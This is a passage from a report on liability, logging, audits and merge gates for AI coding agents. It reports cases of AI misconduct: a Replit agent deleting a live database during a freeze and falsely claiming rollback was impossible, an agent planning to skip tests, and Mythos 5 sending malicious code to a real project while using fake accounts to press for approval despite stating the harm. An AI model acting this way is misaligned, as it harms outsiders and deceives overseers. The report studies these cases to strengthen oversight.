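The owner can't easily discover any of this, because the evidence is in the vendor's internal records. Say the owner has a 25% chance of winning and would spend $20,000 on the case. After the reduction for the shop's own fault, a win is worth $30,000. The expected award is therefore $7,500, and suing would lose the owner $12,500 on average. Suing would make sense only for losses above about $133,000.

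*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts should not treat missing evidence as neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. That would improve the owner's chances, but even with a 50% chance of winning, the expected award would be $15,000, still less than the cost of the case.

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the owner doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that faulty code from the agent caused the loss. Suppose this raises the chance of winning a $30,000 claim to 80% and cuts the cost of suing to $10,000. The expected award is $24,000, which leaves the owner with an expected $14,000 after costs.

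If all 1,000 owners sued, the vendor would pay $24 million in awards and perhaps another $10 million for its own lawyers. The $34 million total is $2.83 per subscriber per month. The owners would keep $14 million after their legal costs, or about 41% of what the vendor would spend.

*Acting with AI* cites the legal scholar David Vladeck, who argues that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI. The paper accepts strict liability for simple tools but favors examining how the person and the agent worked together when the evidence allows it. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a strict liability law, but the law covers only catastrophic harms, so it would not help the shop.

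#### Insurance

The owner could instead buy insurance that pays for the loss regardless of who was at fault. With a $5,000 deductible, the policy would pay $45,000 of a $50,000 loss. If the chance of such a loss is one in a thousand each year, the average payout is $45 a year. If the insurer adds 50% for overheads and profit, the premium is $67.50 a year, or $5.63 a month.

Hobbyists wouldn't need to buy the insurance, so they would not subsidise businesses. The insurer could also charge less to businesses that keep separate backups and release changes gradually, which would reward users for the precautions they are best placed to take.

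Insurance puts much less pressure on the vendor. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue, but under today's contracts the same $120 cap would limit what it could recover. One bad model version could also harm many shops at once. If 500 claimed $45,000 each, insurers would owe $22.5 million and might respond by excluding agent-written code from their policies. *The Agent Economy* (2026) discusses requiring agents themselves to carry liability insurance, which could make premiums reflect how reliable each agent is.

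#### Fixed credits

Finally, the vendor could promise a fixed payment, such as $1,000, for any serious fault that the user can show the agent wrote. A thousand payments a year would cost the vendor $1 million, or about eight cents per subscriber per month. The shop would recover only 2% of its loss but would not need a lawyer.

A schedule of credits would need clear rules about which faults qualify, and some users would exaggerate or invent faults. The vendor could ask for the session log and the later fix as evidence. In return for the credits, it would regularly receive confirmed reports of faults, which would help it notice recurring flaws.

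| Approach | What the owner has to show | Average result for the owner, after legal costs | Cost per subscriber per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | The vendor skipped a reasonable precaution | Nothing, because suing isn't worthwhile | Close to zero for losses of this size |
| Strict liability | The agent's faulty code caused the loss | $14,000 | $2.83 |
| Insurance | The policy covers the loss | $45,000 | $5.63, but only for those who buy it |
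| Fixed credit | The agent wrote a serious fault | $1,000 | $0.08 |

For an ordinary bug that costs a business money, insurance combined with a fixed credit looks better than either kind of lawsuit. The owner recovers most of the loss quickly, and the vendor has at least a small reason to prevent the next bug. This depends on insurers selling such policies at close to the hypothetical price used here.

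Strict liability makes more sense for the shop's customers, who never agreed to the vendor's terms and can't inspect the code. The Future of Life Institute proposes that customers should be able to claim against the developer, the distributor or the business that deployed the AI, with each company's share based on its contribution to the harm. Contracts that push a developer's liability onto other businesses would be void. The proposal would protect the shop from paying the vendor's share, but could also expose the vendor to claims from people it has never dealt with over software it has never seen.

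Fault liability is most useful when a vendor knew that a model kept writing the same dangerous flaw and did not warn anyone. The vendor is then clearly the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and the evidence against it is the same for every victim. If 500 shops shared one lawsuit costing $200,000, each would pay $400 for a 25% chance of recovering $30,000. Anysphere's consumer terms ban class actions, so a law that lifted only the cap would still leave most of those shops with a claim too expensive to bring.

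## What the records show after an incident

A shop that wants compensation for a harmful merged change, even a small fixed credit, has to show what the agent did. A team trying to prevent the same mistake needs much of the same evidence, which comes from three records. The agent's trace records each step of its session, including the instructions it received, the files it read and the commands it ran. The hosting platform's records show what happened to the code, such as who opened the pull request and who merged it. The incident report is the account people write afterwards.

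Commits normally survive as long as the project, but a trace may disappear after a month. A team can therefore know which line caused the harm but be unable to find out why the agent wrote it.

### What an investigator needs from each record

Suppose a shop's coding agent writes the code for a summer sale, and the code charges some customers twice. The faulty line shows how the double charge happens, but not whether the instructions were wrong, the agent misread them, or the agent carried on after a test failed. The shop would fix wrong instructions by writing a better task description, and an ignored test by adding a rule that blocks merges when tests fail.

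The trace is the best place to look for the answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides a trace into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it starts, such as its task, tools and standing instructions. The execution is the loop of steps that follows, which can run from a few calls to thousands. The paper is about benchmark tests, but the same division works for accidents. The paper treats the reasoning text the model generates while working as especially important, because the first signs of what an agent is about to do often appear there.

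*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests. The paper also warns that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the agent's actions, so an investigator should check it against the commands the agent ran. Even so, reasoning saved at the time is better evidence than an explanation the agent gives later, like the Replit agent's.

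Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors, such as training and standing instructions, stay the same from task to task. Contextual factors, such as a missing file or a tool with too much access, are specific to a task or setting. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling the task, such as overlooking an error message, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. Public accounts of the Replit deletion suggest a contextual factor, because development and live use shared one database, and a cognitive error, because the agent ran a destructive command during a freeze. Investigators would need the trace and Replit's internal documents to tell whether the agent's standing instructions also contributed.

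An investigator needs the platform's records to establish the order of events and the identity behind each one: which commits the merge contained, which account approved them, and which rules applied that day. The incident report should add what no computer logged, such as the cost of refunds and what the reviewer remembers. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports on security incidents involving agents should contain. They point out that the people involved may give different accounts of the same incident. Keeping each person's account is probably safer than combining them into one.

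### What the platform keeps

Farrag and Saber looked for the record left by each of their nine steps from task to release. The vendors' documentation gives no expiry date for commits, pull requests or merges. GitHub's audit log, which lists who did what across an organisation, goes back 180 days, but it keeps Git events, such as pushes and clones, for only seven. According to GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*, which gives the same figures, the log displays only the past three months unless the user enters an earlier date, so someone in a hurry could think that older entries had been deleted.

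According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, one field in the log marks the actor as an agent, another identifies the person who started the work, and a session number links the event to the agent's session. Farrag and Saber found the session number listed as a field for only one type of event, the opening of a pull request.

When someone reviews a pull request, the audit log records that they submitted a review but not whether they approved the change or only commented. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* shows that the platform also stores each review on the pull request itself, with a state such as "approved", the ID of the commit under review and the time of submission. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from the published record who endorsed it and on what basis. These stored reviews make that conclusion too strong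 about who endorsed the merge.

The commit identifier matters because code can change after approval. A team can set a pull request to merge automatically once it meets the project's requirements. GitHub cancels the automatic merge if someone without write access pushes new changes, but not if the account pushing them has write access, as an agent's may. If the merge contains commits newer than the one the reviewer approved, perhaps nobody approved the final version.

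Farrag and Saber make a stronger case that records don't show the basis for an approval. Vendors' terms commonly make the user responsible for checking the code, but across four agents and nine steps, the researchers found no record showing that anyone had done so. A reviewer who spent two hours testing the sale code and one who approved it unread can leave the same record. Someone who inspects a change and merges it without submitting a review leaves no record of the inspection. Farrag and Saber cite Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, who inspected agent pull requests by hand and found no visible interaction on 5.5% of the merged ones and no observable reason for 33.1% of the rejections.

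Farrag and Saber made eight specific claims that something was absent from vendors' documentation, and other readers refuted five of them. The claim that there is no record of checking was not one of the eight, and further readings supported it, but a page outside their collection could still describe such a record.

The approver may not be a person either. On September 1, 2026, GitHub announced that administrators can let Copilot's code review approve changes, a setting that is off by default. Cursor's approval product can act through a team's shared service account, and Farrag and Saber found no page stating that GitHub would mark that account as an agent. An investigator who sees an approval from such an account should ask who or what decided to approve the change.

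### A change that causes harm seven months later

Suppose the shop merges the agent's sale code on January 1, 2027. The sale starts on August 1, 212 days later, and customers begin paying twice. The team uses GitHub's website and runs Claude Code on a business plan, with the standard retention settings.

Anthropic keeps business customers' Claude Code sessions for 30 days as standard. The program also keeps a copy on the programmer's computer for 30 days, unless someone changes the setting. Anthropic's Compliance API, a service for organisations that need records of their staff's use, stores sessions from users' machines for six years by default, according to the company's *API and data retention*. The table assumes that the agent's session ended on the day of the merge.

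| Record | Standard retention | On August 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Commits and the merge | No stated expiry | Available |
| Pull request and its reviews | No stated expiry | Available |
| GitHub's audit log | 180 days | Gone since about June 30 |
| GitHub's Git events | 7 days | Gone since about January 8 |
| Session on the programmer's computer | 30 days | Gone since about January 31 |
| Anthropic's standard copy of the session | 30 days | Gone since about January 31 |
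| Session in the Compliance API, if the shop uses it | 6 years | Available until about January 2033 |

The team can still find the faulty line, the account that merged it and the reviewer who approved it. The commit may also include the model's name, which Claude Code adds to its co-author line by default. The task description is still available if someone wrote it in an issue.

Without the six-year copy, the team probably can't find out:

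- what else the programmer told the agent during the session
- which files the agent read, and whether any contained planted instructions
- whether the agent tested the discount itself, and with what result
- who relaxed the project's review rules before the merge, if anyone did
- who cloned the code in the weeks after the merge

Even the six-year copy would not show whether the reviewer tested the discount. The team can ask the reviewer, who would have to remember one pull request from seven months earlier.

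If the sale had started on January 20, the team could have answered most of these questions. Fixes cluster in the first week after a merge, so many investigations probably begin while the trace still exists. But the records expire before anyone finds faults that stay hidden for long, such as the invoice page that exposed customers for fourteen months.

EU law requires organisations to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually. In the shop's case, the six months would have ended on July 1, a month before the sale.

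A team can avoid these limits by copying its records elsewhere before they expire. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a continuous feed of agents' prompts, responses and tool calls that some large customers can save in their own store. These customers can also request past sessions, but only from the last 48 hours. An administrator has to switch these features on, so a team that learns of them only after an incident may already have lost the relevant sessions.

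### A minimum record

The shop could have recorded most of the missing answers by saving a short file with each agent change when it merged. The entries below are invented.

| What to save | Entry for the sale code | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model and agent | The exact version numbers | Which other changes came from the same versions |
| Instructions | The issue, the programmer's later messages and the standing instructions | Whether the agent did what the user asked |
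| Permissions | Could edit code and run tests, but not merge | What the agent could have done without a person |
| Tests run | All passed, but none combined a discount with a gift card | Why testing missed the fault |
| Approver | A named colleague, the approved commit and two test purchases | Who judged the final version, and how |
| Retention period | While the code is in service, plus two years | When the evidence will expire |

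The agent's exact version matters most when several teams have the same problem. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include the version so that investigators can group incidents involving the same system and try to reproduce them.

Permissions need more than a single row. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the freedom an agent has by design from the freedom it exercised during the incident, and the organization should record both. An agent that was allowed to merge, for example, might still have waited for a person's approval. If the agent passed part of the work to another agent, the file should also name the person who started the chain.

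Both research groups would log much more than this. Ezell and colleagues would have every incident report include version numbers, settings, details of the agent's tools and a redacted log. For investigators, developers would keep the complete inputs and outputs, a history of changes to each model version, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it.

Pustozerova and colleagues would also save everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, because an attacker can plant an instruction there that takes effect much later. Their list also includes messages between agents and the access tokens an agent used. However, a log should identify a token without containing it, because otherwise anyone who stole the log could use the token.

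Neither paper tests its list on the full records of a real incident. Ezell and colleagues apply theirs to EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public information showed what happened but not why the agent complied with the email.

A fixed retention period works poorly for code, because code can cause harm for as long as it is in service. The short file could be kept until two years after the code leaves service, which would also cover the time Anysphere allows for claims under state law. The full trace could be deleted after 18 months unless an incident occurred, and 18 months would have been long enough for the invoice page. Ezell and colleagues similarly propose a standard period that developers extend when necessary for an investigation, with longer retention from the start for riskier work such as financial decisions.

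When the approver's entry lists two test purchases, someone else can repeat them. Farrag and Saber describe the view that reading code leaves no natural trace, so a compulsory record of it shows compliance rather than judgement. This is a good argument against a box marked "reviewed", but a weaker one against an entry that can be checked this way.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Traces can contain customers' details, passwords that a programmer pasted in, and conversations that staff expected to stay private. Claude Code stores its local copies in plain text. The longer a company keeps such material, the more a thief can take, and under the GDPR, organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. The short file is much less risky because it leaves out the contents of the files the agent read, though the team should still check the instructions for personal data.

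Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted extracts of full traces in the incident report and showing the complete logs only to investigators. Some businesses pay for a service that stores no sessions, and the researchers accept that this may make a full investigation impossible. Such a business could still keep the short file itself.

Incident reports can also expose trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident at another company to force confidential information into the report. They recommend deciding separately what to store and what to disclose. A public report might use broad categories instead of a narrative, while a court sees the detail. They point to European aviation rules, which require reporting, the removal of names, and protection for the people who report.

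Storing the traces would probably cost far less than the staff time needed to redact and secure them. Suppose a team merges 3,600 agent changes a year, the pace of the OpenAI team described earlier, and each session involves 200 requests of 1 MB. A year's traces take up 720 GB. Keeping them for 18 months would mean storing about 1,080 GB at any time, which would cost around $22 a month at an assumed two cents per gigabyte. GitHub's *What are audit logs?* says that the version customers run on their own servers keeps audit logs indefinitely by default.

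Records also have to be protected from the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent could alter logs to hide what it did if an attacker had taken control of it or someone had programmed it to. Claude Code's local transcript is on the computer where the agent works, so a copy kept elsewhere is better evidence. The team can also compute a short code called a hash from each finished record and store it where the agent can't reach it. If anyone later changes the record, its hash will no longer match the stored one.

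### What an audit can establish

An audit compares records with a rule. Suppose a company requires someone other than the person who set the task to approve every agent change. If it merged 500 agent changes in a year and has short files for 480 of them, an auditor can see at once that 20 files are missing, and can run a script to check the approver's name in the rest. The auditor can also look for merges that contain commits newer than the approved one.

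Other questions, such as whether the agent kept to its instructions, require someone to read the changes. Reading a random sample can give a useful answer. If 5% of the changes went beyond the agent's instructions, the chance that a sample of 60 would contain none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An auditor who finds none in such a sample can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is below 5%. Up to about two dozen changes could still have gone beyond the instructions, and any of them could be serious.

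An audit of these files can't show that a reviewer understood the code or that the code has no faults. It also depends on honest entries, although the date on a stored hash can show that someone wrote a file after the incident.

Only an organisation's owners can open its GitHub audit log, according to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. An insurer, an outside auditor or a customer who paid twice therefore needs the owners' cooperation or a court order. The vendor holds other evidence, such as the agent's standing instructions and the changes between model versions. If the shop and the vendor disagree about who caused a loss, each has a reason to interpret its own logs in its favour, so an independent auditor with access to both sets would be more convincing.

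#### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois will also require independent audits of the largest AI developers, though for a different purpose. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Companies must hire an auditor every year if they train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

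The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. This arrangement could also work for agents' traces.

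The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

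These audits are unlikely to examine the shop's double charges, because they check whether the developer follows its own framework for catastrophic risks. Those risks have the same high thresholds for harm as in California's SB 53. The Act's text limits the audit to the section on that framework and related disclosures, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations in general. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask for traces of the agents that write the developer's own software.

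### Public incident databases

Someone without access to private records can turn to two public collections. Human editors build the entries in the AI Incident Database around published reports. The OECD's monitor collects and classifies news stories automatically. Both include the Replit deletion, which makes them easy to compare.

The AI Incident Database links five press reports to its entry on the Replit agent's deletion of a customer's production database, and its summary states that the agent wrongly claimed a rollback was impossible. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, has a summary and an explanation that the monitor labels as AI-generated. The explanation describes the data loss as permanent, but the customer, Jason Lemkin, got his data back, so a researcher who used only this entry would overstate the harm.

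Incident records edited by people can still have problems. The AI Incident Database entry on the AWS Cost Explorer outage includes Amazon's denial among its five reports, but an automatic classification still gives AI as the main cause. The entry also lists Cost Explorer, the spending tool that went down, as one of the AI systems implicated. The editors date the outage to approximately December 15, 2025, and created the entry more than three months later, on April 5, 2026.

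Neither entry contains the agent's trace, its permissions or the model version. Ezell and colleagues found that both databases generally lack this information because they rely on public reports and voluntary submissions. Such entries can show that a kind of failure has happened and help researchers find cases to study, but they seldom contain enough to establish why the failure happened.

Relying on the press also leaves out less newsworthy harms. Reporters are more likely to cover a deleted database and a chief executive's apology than a shop that refunds 40 customers and corrects one line of code. Neither of these entries concerns a harmful merge. The AI Incident Database accepts "variants", which are similar cases that need not have appeared anywhere else, but neither entry lists any. It also groups variants under the original incident, so ten similar deletions could count as one.

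Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these entries, because the databases contain neither the number of merges nor the share of incidents that the press covered. Suppose agent A has ten entries from ten million merged changes, and agent B has two from one million. B has twice as many entries per merge. But if the press covered one in 100 of A's harmful changes and one in 50 of B's, the real totals were 1,000 and 100, and both agents caused harm once in every 10,000 merges. Code-hosting platforms could supply part of the merge count. To estimate the share of incidents covered, researchers would have to pick merges at random and follow up each one, whether or not anyone had complained.

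## How incidents change what agents are allowed to do

Teams can't get a rate of harm from public databases, but a team whose agent has just broken an online checkout still has to decide what the agent may do next. The team can debate this after every incident or write down the conditions in advance.

A deployment criterion is a condition an agent must meet to gain or keep a certain freedom of action. Deployment here means putting an agent to work, not releasing code. For example, a team might let its agent merge changes to the help pages without review as long as none of its last 500 merges there caused harm. This criterion specifies the freedom, the part of the code, the measurement and the limit. "We only use safe agents" is not a criterion, because no result could show that an agent had failed it.

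### Who sets the criteria

The organisation that uses the agent can set criteria for each part of its own code, because it knows how much harm a mistake there could do. For example, it can let the same agent merge freely into the help pages but never into the payment code, where a mistake could lose a weekend's sales. It can also change these criteria within the hour.

A vendor's criteria apply to everyone who uses the product and determine which customers can have a model, which actions need approval by default, and which tests a new version must pass before it goes on sale. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity partners. After an incident in which AI agents got around technical controls, OpenAI announced stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life, more isolated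 test environments and tighter limits on internet access. Replit separated development and live databases in response to one accident.

When a vendor changes an agent's default settings after an accident, the change also protects users who never heard of the accident. But the same defaults have to suit both hobbyists and banks, and the vendor can reverse the change in the next update. A company that relies on the defaults therefore has no criterion of its own for what agents may do, and accepts whatever the vendor currently thinks is best for the average customer.

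### The gates on offer

Enforcing a criterion requires a gate, which is a control that holds work back until a check is done. The table lists the main gates between an agent's change and the merge, based on the documentation that Farrag and Saber collected.

| Gate | Starting position | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's cloud agent can't approve or merge its own pull request | On, with no documented switch | A user can tell a Copilot session to merge it through Agent Merge |
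| Cursor's product approves only pull requests below a set risk level | Off | Nobody has to read a change rated below that level |
| Claude Code's auto mode blocks merges that no person has approved | On in auto mode, where Pro, Max and Team sessions normally start; off in unattended runs | A person can retry the blocked merge by hand |
| Devin's documentation recommends human review | Advice only | Users can merge, or set up automatic merging, from Devin's own interface |
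| GitHub can require approvals before a merge | Off | Administrators can bypass the rule by default |
| GitHub can cancel an approval when new commits arrive | Off | It has little effect unless the project requires approvals |

The entries marked "off" are partly guesswork, because Farrag and Saber had to infer the default setting for nine of the fifteen mechanisms that can block work, usually from an instruction to turn the mechanism on. Vendors describe all but two of the fifteen as optional or open to bypass. The exceptions are the rule that Copilot can't merge its own work and a prompt that Devin shows before it deploys an application to Devin's own hosting.

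Some gates work only in combination. If Cursor withholds its approval, the merge can still go ahead unless the project's GitHub rules require an approval. Other features work only if a gate is loosened. Cursor's merge queue, which tests and merges waiting pull requests, needs permission to bypass the project's merge restrictions. If a project's rules stop Copilot from committing, GitHub suggests exempting Copilot from them. A team can have a good reason for each exception and still end up with few working gates.

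If a pull request changes the approval policy, Cursor either applies the old policy or requires a person to review the change, so an agent can't relax the rules to get that same change approved. But an agent with approval rights under Cursor's automations can also dismiss reviews, including a colleague's objection.

A platform rule limits an agent more reliably than an instruction does, because the rule doesn't depend on the agent's memory. According to Claude Code's documentation, a limit the user stated in conversation can disappear when the program shortens a long session to save space. A team that wants a person to approve the final version of every agent change should require an approval on GitHub, cancel that approval when new commits arrive, apply the rule to administrators, and make sure no account an agent can use counts as an approver.

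### Amazon's outages and its 90-day rules

In the first week of March 2026, Amazon's online shop had several serious outages. NDTV, summarising a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives figures for two of them. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders worldwide. An outage on March 5 lost 6.3 million orders. Wharton's commentary *Governing AI Agents* describes a six-hour failure that week which blocked checkout, account access and prices for millions of customers.

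Dave Treadwell, who runs Amazon's e-commerce services, told staff the trend began in the third quarter of 2025. According to Wharton, internal documents linked it to "Gen-AI assisted changes".

Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Two people had to review a change, and engineers had to record it in an internal documentation and approval tool and use an automated system that enforces the company's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". He also promised more lasting safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others on AI agents.

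Amazon then disputed the role of AI, saying that only one of the incidents had directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not the cause. It said an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This was presumably the March 2 outage, which NDTV says was partly triggered by Amazon's AI assistant, Q. The two accounts are compatible, because bad advice from Q can help cause an outage even if a person makes the change. But by Amazon's account, neither outage was caused by a merged change that a coding agent had written.

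#### Whether the rules fitted the causes

The March 5 outage followed a change that someone deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Requiring a second reviewer would not stop a change that skips review altogether. The approval tool would help if the release system blocks any change without a record in it. Otherwise, engineers could bypass the tool just as they could bypass the old process.

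Two reviewers are a weaker remedy for the outdated wiki, because while they might know that the page was wrong, they might also check the change against the same page and approve it. Deleting or dating old pages, and requiring the agent to show which page its advice came from and when someone last updated it, would be more direct. Wharton similarly recommends making agents cite current sources.

The reported losses also suggest that a rule covering only AI-assisted work would have missed most of the damage. The March 5 outage accounted for 98% of the 6.42 million orders lost in the two outages, and if Amazon's account is right, it did not involve AI tools. Wharton writes that Amazon added senior-engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes, while the rules NDTV describes cover all changes to the 335 systems, regardless of who or what wrote them. The broader rule fits the losses better and is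 easier to enforce, since nobody has to establish whether an assistant helped.

Extra review takes a lot of staff time at this scale. If each of the 335 systems had 20 changes a week and the second reviewer spent 20 minutes on each, the rule would take about 2,200 hours a week, or the full-time work of 56 people. That may still cost less than millions of lost orders, but it explains why Amazon made the rule temporary.

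Ninety days without a serious outage would not prove that the rules had worked. Companies impose such rules after unusually bad weeks, and an ordinary quarter usually follows such a week anyway. If serious outages normally came once every two months, about 22% of 90-day periods would pass without one even if the rules had no effect.

### An attempted attack that became a test

A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, led the institute to change its own criteria and gave others a test for new models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among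 the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 sent a pull request containing malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to press for its approval. SC Media reports that a student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, noticed the code and warned the project's maintainer. Two accounts argued with him, and he began to doubt himself. He did not realise that both belonged to an agent. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request without merging it, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

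The maintainer's control over merging stopped this attack, with help from a stranger. A vendor's limits on its own agent's official account would not have helped, because this agent used accounts that looked like ordinary people's. Projects that accept outside contributions therefore need to control merging for every contributor, not only for accounts openly identified as agents.

AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its security tests and now requires a justification for it. The institute is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is adding checks that the agent can solve the task as intended, because some runs had given the agent misleading instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

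#### Replaying the moment before the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation to see what would have stopped the model. Long agent sessions are periodically condensed into a summary. The researchers made such a summary just before Mythos 5 submitted its change, then let a model continue from it for up to 50 turns. Software simulated the response to each action, so nothing reached the real internet.

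The researchers then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person who wasn't involved in the test. In separate runs, they asked the model about the situation instead of letting it continue.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when working on the task, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With an added section explicitly prohibiting the attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of attacks could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

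Six of the seven models compared, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would cause real harm. For GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1, this gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's separate replay, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the session, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

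A team therefore can't judge an agent by asking what it would do, and reading its reasoning isn't enough either. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which models attacked included reasoning about real harm. Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. It treated a file of instructions for a coding assistant as evidence that the project belonged to an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. A monitor that reads this reasoning may find what looks like a harmless explanation, so a gate should respond to the action itself, such as an attempt to change someone else's project.

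#### The wider test on eight models

Järviniemi and colleagues also created 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
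| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

These rates come from models working on difficult security challenges with their filters off, and each run began with a summary of failed attempts. They do not measure how often models commit sabotage in ordinary programming.

The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in the table also have different explanations. When Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, the explanation in its reasoning was mostly harm or the limits of the task. For GPT-5.5 it was mostly practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might attack where the obstacles were easier to overcome. A criterion based only on the final count would rate the two models as equally safe.

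Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, which makes its 32% figure hard to apply to real work.

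AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The same reasoning supports keeping a merge gate for an agent that passes every test.

#### A replay for an ordinary fault

A software team can build the same kind of test from its own incidents. After finding the invoice page with no permission check, it can restore a private copy of the project as it was before that change and give each version of the agent the original task 20 times. Suppose the old version omits the check in 6 of its 20 runs and the new version never does. If both versions were equally likely to make the mistake, all six failures would come from the old one only about 1% of the time.

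Twenty runs can be this informative because they concentrate on a known weakness, but they give no information about faults the shop hasn't seen yet. A vendor may also have trained the new version on that mistake without improving its performance on similar tasks, so the shop should vary the task, for example by asking for a page of receipts or delivery addresses.

### How many merges show that an agent is safe enough

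A team has to learn from experience about faults nobody has thought of. It might require that fewer than one agent merge in 1,000 causes harm. A hundred merges without harm are weak evidence that an agent meets this standard, because an agent that caused harm in one merge out of 100 on average would still have a 37% chance of producing the same record.

If the rate of harm per merge is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* merges is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* × *n* is about 3. After *n* harmless merges, a team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 merges with no harm.

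That assumes the team notices every harm. If half go unseen, an agent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 will appear to have a rate of 1 in 2,000, so the team needs 6,000 clean merges. It needs more if it sees any harm during those merges.

| Harmful merges seen | Merges needed if the team sees every harm | Merges needed if it sees half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 12,600 |
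| 3 | 7,750 | 15,500 |

The OpenAI team merged about 300 agent changes a month. At that rate, 3,000 merges take ten months and 6,000 take twenty. A small team that merges 20 a week would need almost three years to reach 3,000. The most recent merges shouldn't count yet, because any faults in them have had little time to cause harm.

The calculation also assumes that future work resembles past work. Three thousand harmless edits to help pages don't qualify an agent to change the payment code. The calculation assumes that merges are independent too, but one misunderstanding about how the shop stores prices can cause errors in ten changes in a week. When errors can cluster like this, a run of clean merges is weaker evidence than its length suggests.

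#### Comparing an agent with people

A team might prefer to ask whether its agent is worse than its programmers. In the study of verified fixes from 2025, 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges needed one. To detect a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a common formula for the number of merges in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while limiting false alarms to 5%. At these rates, the comparison requires about 2,500 agent merges and 2,500 human merges. A team that merged 300 changes a month, half of them from agents, would need about 17 months to reach those numbers.

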